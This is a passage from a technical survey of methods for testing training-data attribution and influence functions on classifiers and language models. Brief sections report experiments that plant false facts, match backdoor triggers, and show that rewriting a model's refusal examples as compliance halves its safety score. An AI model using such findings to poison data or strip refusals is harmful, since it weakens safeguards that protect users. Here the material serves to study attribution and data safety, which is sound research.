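$$\frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma^2/r}},$$

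which is 0.01 for one run.

Removing many examples at once strengthens the signal. If effects add up, the total effects of random sets of $k$ examples out of $n$ have a standard deviation of $\sigma_a\sqrt{k(n-k)/(n-1)}$, where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the individual effects. For sets of 5,000 examples out of 10,000, the standard deviation of the total effects is 0.05, which raises the best achievable correlation to 0.45 with one run per set and 0.85 with ten. A leave-one-out test would need 2,500 runs per example to reach 0.45.

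*RL-IF* (2026), which tracks influence in reinforcement learning, describes the signal-to-noise ratio of single samples as extremely low. Its evaluation therefore also removes 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples and averages the results of 32 retrainings for each. In reinforcement learning, removing samples also changes the data that the retrained policy later collects.

### The linear datamodeling score

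Park and colleagues proposed the LDS as a standard test on random subsets. The tester draws $m$ random subsets $T_1,\dots,T_m$, each containing the same fraction of the training set, and trains a model on each. Let $\hat\theta(T_j)$ be the resulting parameters and $a_i$ the score of example $i$, meaning the predicted change in $f$ when that example is removed. Then

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(\hat\theta(T_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\notin T_j}a_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

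where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. The tester computes this for each query and averages the results. Park and colleagues give the scores the opposite sign and add them up over the examples that stay, which produces the same order.

In the example of the mean, let $f$ be the mean and train once on each pair of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. The last column shows the predictions of a faulty method that swaps the scores of 1 and 2.

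| Numbers removed | Mean of the rest | Original estimator | Faulty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 and 6 | 2.0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 1 and 6 | 2.5 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The original estimator ranks the six subsets correctly, so its LDS is 1, even though every predicted change is half the true one. The faulty method ranks four subsets each one place off, so its LDS is $1-\frac{6\times4}{6\times35}\approx0.89$.

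The LDS depends on subset size. Random subsets differ most in their total effect when they contain half the data, so halves give the clearest signal. But removing half the data also removes much of the curvature, which can make the sum of single-example scores a poor prediction of the effect. An LDS from subsets that leave out 1% of the data, as in the tests of MAGIC, is therefore not comparable with one from random halves.

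Retraining on random halves of the data also almost never tests the effect of removing every copy of a duplicated document. If the model learns a fact from ten copies of a document, a random half omits all ten about once in 1,024 draws, so a test with 100 subsets will probably not include such a case.

The LDS requires retraining the model many times, but the same retrained models can be used to test every method and query. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) evaluates GPT-2 on 100 half-size subsets whose retraining losses were already public, so its LDS test required no new training.

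### Removing the top of the ranking

A third test removes only the highest-ranked examples and retrains. Their effects should have the same sign, so the total effect grows in proportion to the number removed, while the total for a random set grows with the square root of that number. If effects are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_a=0.001$, removing the most helpful 100 of 10,000 examples would raise the loss by about 0.27, while removing a random 100 would typically change it by 0.01. A few retrainings can therefore detect a good ranking, although each method and each set of queries needs separate retrainings.

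The GPT-2 study also ran this test. It ranked the training texts by their summed influence on 50 validation texts, removed between 50 and 300 of them in steps of 50, and retrained the model with five random seeds at each step, for a total of 30 runs per method and storage budget. As a control, it removed the same number of random texts, to separate the value of the ranking from the effects of having less data and of training again.

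The test does not measure how well examples below the cutoff are ranked. A correct ranking can also score poorly, because the ten examples with the largest individual effects may not be the ten whose joint removal has the largest effect.

### Finding mislabelled examples

Testing whether a method can find mislabelled examples takes no retraining. The tester changes some labels on purpose, ranks the training examples by their estimated influence on their own loss, and counts how many changed labels appear near the top. Deng and colleagues explain in their survey that if removing an example greatly raises the loss on it, the model could not have learned to predict it from the rest of the data, so the example is probably an outlier or an error.

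A method can pass these tests without a good estimate of curvature. In a two-class logistic regression, the length of an example's gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to its label. This factor is 0.05 for a correct label with $p=0.95$ and 0.95 for a wrong label with $p=0.05$. For similar inputs, the squared lengths differ by a factor of 361, so the wrong label will rank higher with all but the worst curvature matrices. This explains how squared gradient length could do so well at cleaning photograph labels in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Park and colleagues add that such scores may depend too much on the details of the task to be compared across settings.

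### DATE-LM

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods for language models on three tasks: selecting training data, filtering out unsafe examples and tracing facts. It also included methods that do not estimate influence. BM25, a search-engine formula, scores two texts by the words they share, and representation similarity compares the model's internal activations for each.

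No method did best on every task. In the data selection task, Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on the examples that each method chose for one of three benchmarks. Two gradient methods scored below random selection on all three benchmarks, at 11 times the computation. Random selection averaged 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6, compared with 58.4, 57.8 and 65.5 for cosine similarity of gradients and 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2 for LESS, which was built for data selection. A weighted form of representation similarity did best on two of the three benchmarks.

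Gradient methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues planted false facts by consistently swapping one entity for another, such as Google for Microsoft, in half of the relevant training examples. They collected the test questions to which the model reliably gave the planted answer, removed the ten top-ranked training examples per entity, and retrained. The table gives the percentage of those questions that still received the planted answer, so lower is better.

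| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 27.3 |
| Representation similarity | 13.3 | 28.3 | 20.2 |
| Gradient inner product | 17.0 | 24.1 | 32.5 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 12.7 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| LESS | 12.4 | 14.8 | 23.0 |
| DataInf | 15.5 | 19.4 | – |
| EK-FAC | 15.5 | 14.8 | – |

Most differences in the first two columns are too small to interpret. The test set had about 275 questions, and Pythia gave the planted answer to only 9% of them, or about 25, so a gap of 4 points is about one question. The 8-billion-parameter model gave the planted answer to 44%, so the lead of gradient cosine similarity there is much more convincing. The comparison has no random-removal control. The questions were also chosen because the original model answered them in a particular way, so even retraining on all the data might lower the rate.

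The table shows how much the results of two tests can differ on an older fact-tracing benchmark, in which each fact has ten known supporting examples in the training set. The first test counts how many of those examples BM25 and LESS each ranked in their top 50. The second counts how many facts the model still recalled after retraining without each method's top ten examples.

| Model | Support found, BM25 | Support found, LESS | Facts recalled, BM25 | Facts recalled, LESS |
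|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.780 | 0.174 | 0.493 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.858 | 0.165 | 0.357 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.866 | 0.036 | 0.393 | 0.293 |

On the largest model, LESS found less than 4% of the supporting examples, yet removing the examples it selected harmed the model more. This may be because the model had already learned many of these facts in pretraining, so the supporting examples added little, while it learned from other examples how to answer this kind of question.

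A test on unsafe data gave a similar result. Wildguard, a classifier that detects unsafe text, was much better on average than LESS at finding unsafe examples when fewer than 100 were mixed with 10,000 harmless ones. But when Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples each method ranked highest and retrained, removing those chosen by LESS led to the lowest rate of unsafe answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The individual differences are noisy. On one dataset, representation similarity found the unsafe examples almost perfectly, yet removing its top 30 raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe answers from 60% to 74%.

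### The case that influence functions fail on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with low-rank adapters and compared LiSSA, DataInf and the gradient inner product with representation similarity. In one test, 20 of 250 training examples taught the model to answer harmful requests. For a harmful answer from Llama, the top-ranked example was harmful 7.3% of the time with DataInf, 0.3% with LiSSA and 97.7% with representation similarity, compared with 8% for a random pick. The influence methods also did worse than representation similarity at matching examples by class and by backdoor trigger, except on an arithmetic dataset where every method did well.

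Most of these tests assume that the influential examples are those with the matching label, but the DATE-LM results show that this assumption can be wrong. Li and colleagues did retrain models on the subsets that each method selected, and representation similarity again did best on two of three datasets. Their experiment measured how useful the selected examples are for training, but they did not measure the effect of removing those examples.

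They offer three explanations for the failure. The first is that the Hessian of a large model has low rank, so its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity, with an error of about $\|H\|/\lambda^2$. But low rank alone does not guarantee this. If one direction has curvature 10 and the rest have none, damping of 0.1 gives an inverse of 0.099 in that direction and 10 in the others. The inverse is then far from a multiple of the identity in the directions where the training gradients lie. The result does hold when damping is much larger than every eigenvalue. The experimental results may instead be due to the particular approximations used, since DataInf's approximate inverse is often close to a multiple of the identity anyway.

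The second explanation is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence. The influence methods' accuracy fluctuated between checkpoints, while accuracy for representation similarity stayed high. DataInf's accuracy rose and fell with that of the plain inner product, which suggests that gradients drove both results.

The third explanation, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that a change in parameters need not reflect a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. However, an attribution score also depends on the direction of the movement. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, so the movements were almost perpendicular ($0.13\sqrt2\approx0.18$), and a query's gradient could easily align more closely with one than with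 the other.

### Removing 60,000 sentences

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested influence rankings by retraining at an unusually large scale. They trained five language models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, then used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. The models had to give the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Dai and colleagues set aside sentences that directly contain the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained the models from the same initial parameters with the same data order.

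They compared this with removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and with removing the 60,000 that share the most words with the test pairs. The table gives average accuracy in percent for six of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon | All data | Without random | Without word overlap | Without influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular and irregular plurals | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
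| Determiner–noun agreement | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| Superlative quantifiers | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 40.1 |
| Words licensed by "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| Reflexives in reconstructed clauses | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

Removing the influential sentences lowered scores more than removing random ones for every phenomenon and every model, by a median of about 12 points. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those of another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3.

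A model that had only lost a rule would score about 50%. Several retrained models scored well below that, so they consistently preferred the wrong sentence. Removal probably changed which superficial pattern those models relied on. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether influence scores predict the size of an effect.

The test required 275 trained models and about 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs, while computing the scores took 190 hours on slower GPUs. For the two phenomena tested this way, removing only the top 20,000 sentences did about 60% as much damage as removing 60,000, which suggests that the order within the removed group was informative too.

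### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, also changed 2.5% of the training data but found that deletion had little effect. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instruction examples and used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 that most supported a behaviour and the 1,600 that most opposed it. The main behaviour they studied was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses.

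Deletion and doubling had unstable effects, no better than with random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the number of examples or the weight did not help. Rewriting had a much stronger effect. On the 7-billion-parameter model, rewriting the supporting examples as abstentions raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 47% to 60%, and rewriting the opposing ones raised it to 63%, compared with 50% for random examples.

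They repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests. These are the results on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where higher scores are safer. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Supporting refusal | Opposing refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
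| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the supporting examples lowered the score, although an increase was expected. Rewriting the responses in those examples as compliance halved the score. Rewriting random examples would have caused about half of that drop, because rewriting any 1,600 responses this way teaches the model to comply.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influential examples offer leverage that reweighting does not reveal. To first order, replacing an example $z$ with a rewritten version $z'$ changes $f$ by

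$$\frac1n\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\big[\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)-\nabla\ell(z',\hat\theta)\big].$$

The ranking uses only the first gradient, but the size of the change may come mostly from the second. Success at rewriting therefore shows that the ranking finds instructions related to the behaviour, but not that the scores predict the effect of deleting those examples. The deletion results suggest that the scores don't predict this effect.

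The two studies' results may differ because Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the models learned only from the ranked data. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models for one pass, and those models could have learned to abstain or refuse from pretraining or from the other 62,400 examples. Dai and colleagues also divided each score by a measure of gradient size to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. Neither study tested which difference matters.

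### Why the tests disagree and when to use them

Two tests can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. Suppose ten of 10,000 training examples each have an effect of 1, and the effects of the others are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Method A scores the ten correctly and gives everything else zero. Method B gives the ten zero and scores everything else correctly. If effects add up and retraining has no noise, then on random halves A's predictions have a correlation of 0.30 with the outcomes and B's have 0.95. B therefore does better on the LDS, where the many small effects dominate. But removing A's top ten changes $f$ by 10, while removing B's top ten changes it by about 3.4, so A does better on the top-removal test, where the few large effects matter most.

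Dividing scores by gradient length has a similar effect. In DATE-LM, cosine similarity beat the inner product at finding unsafe examples because a few examples with long gradients no longer filled the top of the list. But an example's predicted effect is proportional to its gradient length. Normalizing discards that information, so it could lower an LDS.

The choice of test should depend on the intended use. Someone deciding which data sources to drop needs predictions for many combinations of data, as in the LDS, though removing whole sources would be more realistic than removing random subsets. For explaining one answer, a better test is to remove the top-ranked examples for that answer and retrain, with several seeds and a random control. A method for cleaning labels should find known errors and also improve accuracy after retraining. A data selection method should be tested against models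 trained on random data or on data chosen by a low-compute baseline. A developer who plans to rewrite examples should test rewriting. Leave-one-out tests are most useful where training is nearly deterministic, as in convex models or runs with a fixed seed. Editing a model to remove a class requires a separate test that compares the edited model with a retrained one, which none of these tests does.

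## Tests of whether top-ranked examples share the query's class or property

If a network labels a photograph as a cat, we might expect the training example with the highest attribution score to be a cat too, and researchers test attribution methods by checking whether it is. In its basic form, this test needs no edited or retrained model, so it takes far less computation than class-removal edits or retraining-based scores. Unlike them, it measures resemblance to the query, and an example can resemble the query without having much effect on the model's answer.

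### Same class and same subclass

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed two such tests. A method passes the identical-class test on a query if its top-ranked training example has the label that the model predicted for the query. The identical-subclass test uses a model trained to distinguish two new classes, made by merging the original classes at random. A method passes if its top-ranked example comes from the query's original class, which the model never saw as a label.

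If the $C$ original classes are equally common, random scores pass either test $1/C$ of the time, as *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) points out. A method that matched only the merged label would pass the subclass test about $2/C$ of the time.

Hanawa and colleagues used six datasets of images, text and tabular data, with logistic regression and small neural networks. The table gives the average share of queries on which each score passed.

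| Score | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence function, normalized | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient inner product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of last-layer activations | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all hidden activations | 0.871 | 0.738 |

On CIFAR-10, the influence function passed the class test about 10% of the time, which is the rate for random scores. Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, but its near-perfect class score is less impressive than it looks. In logistic regression, the gradient cosine factors in the same way as the last-layer product described earlier:

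$$\cos(r,r')\cos(x,x'),$$

where $x$ is the input and $r$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The entry of $r$ for an example's own label is negative and all the others are positive, so $\cos(r,r')$ is never negative for two examples with the same label. If a ten-class model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, $\cos(r,r')$ is 1 for equal labels and −1/9 for different ones. The label is therefore built into the score. A logistic regression on CIFAR-10 that classified only 35% of images correctly still gave gradient cosine a perfect result.

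The subclass test is harder because the gradient does not directly record the original class. On the seven neural networks, gradient cosine averages 0.72, slightly below the 0.74 for all hidden activations. Gradient cosine has the highest average in the table, but that average includes the logistic regressions, which have no hidden activations to compare. On MNIST, however, the activation score's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking from an untrained network, so much of it did not depend on what the network had learned.

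### Why one example can top every list

An influence score is an inner product of two gradients after a correction for curvature, so it equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The query gradient's length is the same for every training example, so a training example with a very long gradient ranks high for any query whose gradient is even slightly aligned with its own. Mislabelled and unusual examples tend to have such gradients. Hanawa and colleagues found that the influence function and the gradient inner product ranked only such extreme examples at the top, often regardless of class.

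*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured the overlap between lists of the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The lists from influence functions contained only 4,869 different images, and the network gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of 0.511.

### Limiting an example's effect on the whole model

RelatIF divides an example's effect on the query by its effect on the model as a whole. Suppose we may change example $i$'s weight by any amount $\epsilon$, provided that the parameters move no further than $\delta$. The parameters move by $|\epsilon|\,\|H^{-1}g_i\|$, where $g_i$ is the example's gradient, so the largest permitted weight change is $\delta/\|H^{-1}g_i\|$. The largest possible change in the measured quantity $f$ is then

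$$\delta\,\frac{|\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}g_i|}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|}.$$

Since $\delta$ is the same for every example, the ranking depends only on the fraction.

A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses, with labels drawn from its own predictions. If the curvature matrix is the Fisher matrix $F$, the loss on an example with gradient $u$ changes by about $-\epsilon\,u^{\top}F^{-1}g_i$. The average of $uu^{\top}$ is $F$, so the expected square is

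$$\epsilon^2g_i^{\top}F^{-1}FF^{-1}g_i=\epsilon^2g_i^{\top}F^{-1}g_i.$$

The same argument now gives the score

$$\frac{\nabla f^{\top}F^{-1}g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^{\top}F^{-1}g_i}},$$

which is the ordinary influence score divided by the square root of the example's score with itself. Apart from the query's length, it is the cosine between the corrected gradients $F^{-1/2}\nabla f$ and $F^{-1/2}g_i$.

For example, suppose the curvature matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and two queries have gradients $(2,1)$ and $(-2,1)$. Two ordinary training examples each have a gradient in the same direction as one query's, and an outlier has a much longer gradient.

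| Training example | Gradient | Raw score, query 1 | Raw score, query 2 | Cosine, query 1 | Cosine, query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | (−0.4, 0.2) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Outlier | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

By raw score, the outlier leads for both queries. By cosine, A leads for the first and B for the second.

On CIFAR-10, RelatIF raised the average number of different images in the top-five lists from 4,869 to 26,430, and their average probability from 0.511 to 0.928. Barshan and colleagues also retrained a logistic regression on MNIST without the top example for each of 100 test images. Removing the top examples from influence functions changed the parameters by 0.039 on average, and removing those from RelatIF changed them by about a tenth as much.

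However, normalization does not always help. In the tests of Hanawa and colleagues, it raised the influence function's class score from 0.09 to 0.82 on an MNIST network, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 on a CIFAR-10 network. Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix gave a normalized score of 0.93 on the same CIFAR-10 network. The difference between the Hessian and Fisher scores was just as large for logistic regression, where the Hessian equals the true Fisher matrix. The low scores may therefore come from the approximation of the inverse Hessian, which normalization cannot fix.

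### TrackStar

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2025 for language-model pretraining, applies the same idea to compressed gradients. As Sindlinger and colleagues describe it, the method projects each gradient to a short sketch $Pg$, corrects it for curvature and scales it to length 1. The score is

$$\cos\big(R^{-1/2}P\nabla f,\;R^{-1/2}Pg_i\big),\qquad R=\alpha R_{\text{query}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{train}},$$

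where $R_{\text{train}}$ and $R_{\text{query}}$ are the averages of the sketches' outer products over the training texts and the queries.

The query term reduces the weight of features that all the queries share, such as the wording of a question template. If a direction has a mean square of 1 in the training sketches and 99 in the query sketches, $\alpha=0.5$ gives a value of 50, and the correction divides that component by about 7. With the training term alone, the correction would leave the component unchanged. TrackStar sets $\alpha$ automatically to reduce the weight of about 1,000 such components. The original version also rescales gradients by the optimizer's running averages.

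Scaling gradients to length 1 can favour very short texts. One mention of a city contributes a small part of the gradient in a long sentence, but most of it in a fragment such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that this is why 22% of the top-ranked texts for factual queries had no finite verb.

### A controlled test in pretraining

A shared label is weak evidence that a model learned from an example. In *Under the Influence*, published in November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested properties that they could remove from the training data. They split a corpus into sentences with and without a target property, then trained one GPT-2-style model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and measured what share of the ten top-ranked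 sentences for each query had the property.

The training text was a sample of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed documents, in amounts from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues removed repeated sentences, because duplicates make attribution harder to interpret. They chose four grammatical properties:

- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars")
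- words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?")
- reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself")

Each query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. The main ranking ordered a sample of 5 million training sentences by influence contrast, which is each sentence's score for the correct version minus its score for the incorrect one.

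They compared the identity matrix, TrackStar's matrix (here without the optimizer term) and K-FAC. All three scores were cosines, so the experiment does not test whether normalization helps. The table gives the results for the largest models. "Lost" queries are those that only the full model got right, and "gained" queries are those that only the filtered model got right.

| Property | Accuracy, full / filtered (%) | Lost / gained | Identity (%) | TrackStar (%) | K-FAC (%) |
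|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" quantifiers | 98.1 / 91.3 | 69 / 1 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "Anymore" and similar | 86.0 / 54.0 | 33 / 1 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question word order | 58.7 / 44.5 | 191 / 49 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | 75.0 / 49.9 | 354 / 103 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

The tests on facts used statements that link two entities, such as a country and its capital, and also included a model trained on Wikipedia. They covered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences. Filtering removed those sentences, as well as sentences that mentioned only one of the entities, unless that entity was too common. Sentences with both entities filled at most 35% of the best method's top-ten places on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

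Most of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the query. For "The boy hurt himself", they included sentences like "The boy hurt his knee". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities. Retrieval also depended heavily on particular words. For the four grammatical properties, between 79% and 99% of K-FAC's hits contained the same item as the query, such as the same reflexive, instead of another member of its group.

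BM25, which only compares shared words, scored 100% on reflexives. The two sentences in a reflexive query differ only in the reflexive, and Sindlinger and colleagues built the target set by searching for those same words, so a method can score high on this test by matching words alone. BM25 equalled the best influence method on question word order and did worse on everything else.

The contrast also gives the methods an advantage they would lack in ordinary use, where nobody supplies a matching incorrect sentence. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for "there" quantifiers, question word order and facts, but much worse for reflexives and words like "anymore".

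### Agreement among methods

Methods that measure the same kind of influence should produce similar rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. The study used low-rank adapters to fine-tune seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, and scored 1,000 documents for each combination.

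Methods that used the same kind of information had similar internal representations of the documents, but their rankings were often only moderately correlated. Rankings from gradients were almost uncorrelated with rankings from text embeddings. These patterns held across models. In examples that Schoenegger and Roth inspected by hand, BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates, while methods based on gradients, internal states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff.

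Schoenegger and Roth also measured whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 0.65 only for shared words and text embeddings. They conclude that two methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents even when their full rankings barely correlate.

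The mathematics does not support that conclusion. For each query, they fitted a logistic regression with one input, the difference between the first method's scores, and no intercept. Such a model can only copy the first method's order or reverse it. Apart from ties and a small shift from centring the differences, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings for that query. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore means a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5. If accuracy is high but the average correlation is near zero, the two methods must agree on some queries and give reversed orders on others. Schoenegger and Roth report this combination for gradient products and a Hessian-based score. Their formula for the Hessian-based score has a minus sign that the gradient products lack, so part of the disagreement may come from the sign convention.

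### Influence on a class or a concept

A single query may poorly represent the behaviour that someone wants to explain. The simplest remedy is to let $f$ be the total loss on a set of test examples, such as a whole class. Because influence is linear in $\nabla f$, a training example's raw score for the class is the sum of its raw scores for the examples in that class. Cosine scores do not add this way because each query's cosine has a different divisor.

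*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how strongly a concept is active inside the model. Let $a(x,\theta)$ be the activations at one layer for input $x$, and let $v$ be a direction in that layer that represents a concept such as "evil". The method uses $f(\theta)=v^{\top}a(x,\theta)$ in the ordinary influence formula, so the score depends less on the exact wording of an answer. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, standard influence functions highlighted training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence highlighted data about criminality, oppression and conspiracy theories.

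Researchers compared Concept Influence with standard influence functions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical mistakes or extreme opinions. They then removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. Concept Influence outperformed standard influence functions on all four datasets. The two methods' scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets, so changing the target changed the ranking considerably.

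Kowal and colleagues also tested a score that uses no gradients or curvature and measures only how active the concept is on each training example. It was about 20 times as fast as Concept Influence. It did well when the training data resembled the evaluation questions, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes. It did best overall on a real set of assistant conversations. A model fine-tuned on the 5% of examples with the safest scores followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of about 2.3. The method doesn't estimate the effect of training on an example, so relevance alone can be enough for filtering data.

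### Relevance and the effect of removal

The main objection to these tests is that an example can affect a prediction without resembling the query. In the worked example with the outlier, the raw scores correctly give the first-order effect of removal. Removing the outlier would raise the loss on the first query 7.5 times as much as removing A, even though A has the higher cosine. RelatIF ranks A above the outlier because it allows A's weight to change about 11 times as much as the outlier's, while removal changes both weights equally.

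Hanawa and colleagues designed their tests to check whether an explanation would seem plausible to users, so a low score on the identical-class test is not evidence that a method predicts retraining badly. The fact-tracing results in DATE-LM also show that an example's relevance can differ from its effect. LESS found few supporting examples, but removing the examples it chose did more damage than removing those chosen by BM25.

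Controlled data partly address this objection, because if a model loses an ability when the target sentences are missing, those sentences, as a group, helped produce it. Sindlinger and colleagues also found that, under nearly all definitions of learning they tried, influence methods retrieved more target sentences for queries the model had learned from those sentences than for queries it had not. The difference was small for reflexives and question word order.

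This evidence is strongest for "there" quantifiers and words like "anymore", where the model lost 69 and 33 queries after filtering and gained only one in each case. It is much weaker for facts, where the model trained on filtered Wikipedia lost 261 but gained 158. The two models saw their data in different orders, and Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed, so many of the 261 losses may be ordinary variation between training runs. Some gains could be real effects, since removing sentences about Warsaw also makes Warsaw a less likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

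The filters also misclassified some sentences. In a hand-checked sample for question word order, only 62% of the sentences the filter selected had the property, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that had it. That row of the table therefore counts some sentences without the property as hits and some with it as misses.

Even with perfect filters, knowing that a model needs a group of sentences to learn an ability does not tell us how to rank each sentence. If 10,000 target sentences each contribute 0.001 to the ability, they contribute 10 together, but a sentence outside the group that contributes 0.01 should still rank above all of them. A method that ranks this sentence first would correctly identify the sentence whose removal matters most, but it would lose precision on this test. To find out whether top-ranked sentences outside the target set are mistakes or real causes, researchers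 have to remove them and retrain, as Dai and colleagues did for 15 grammatical phenomena.
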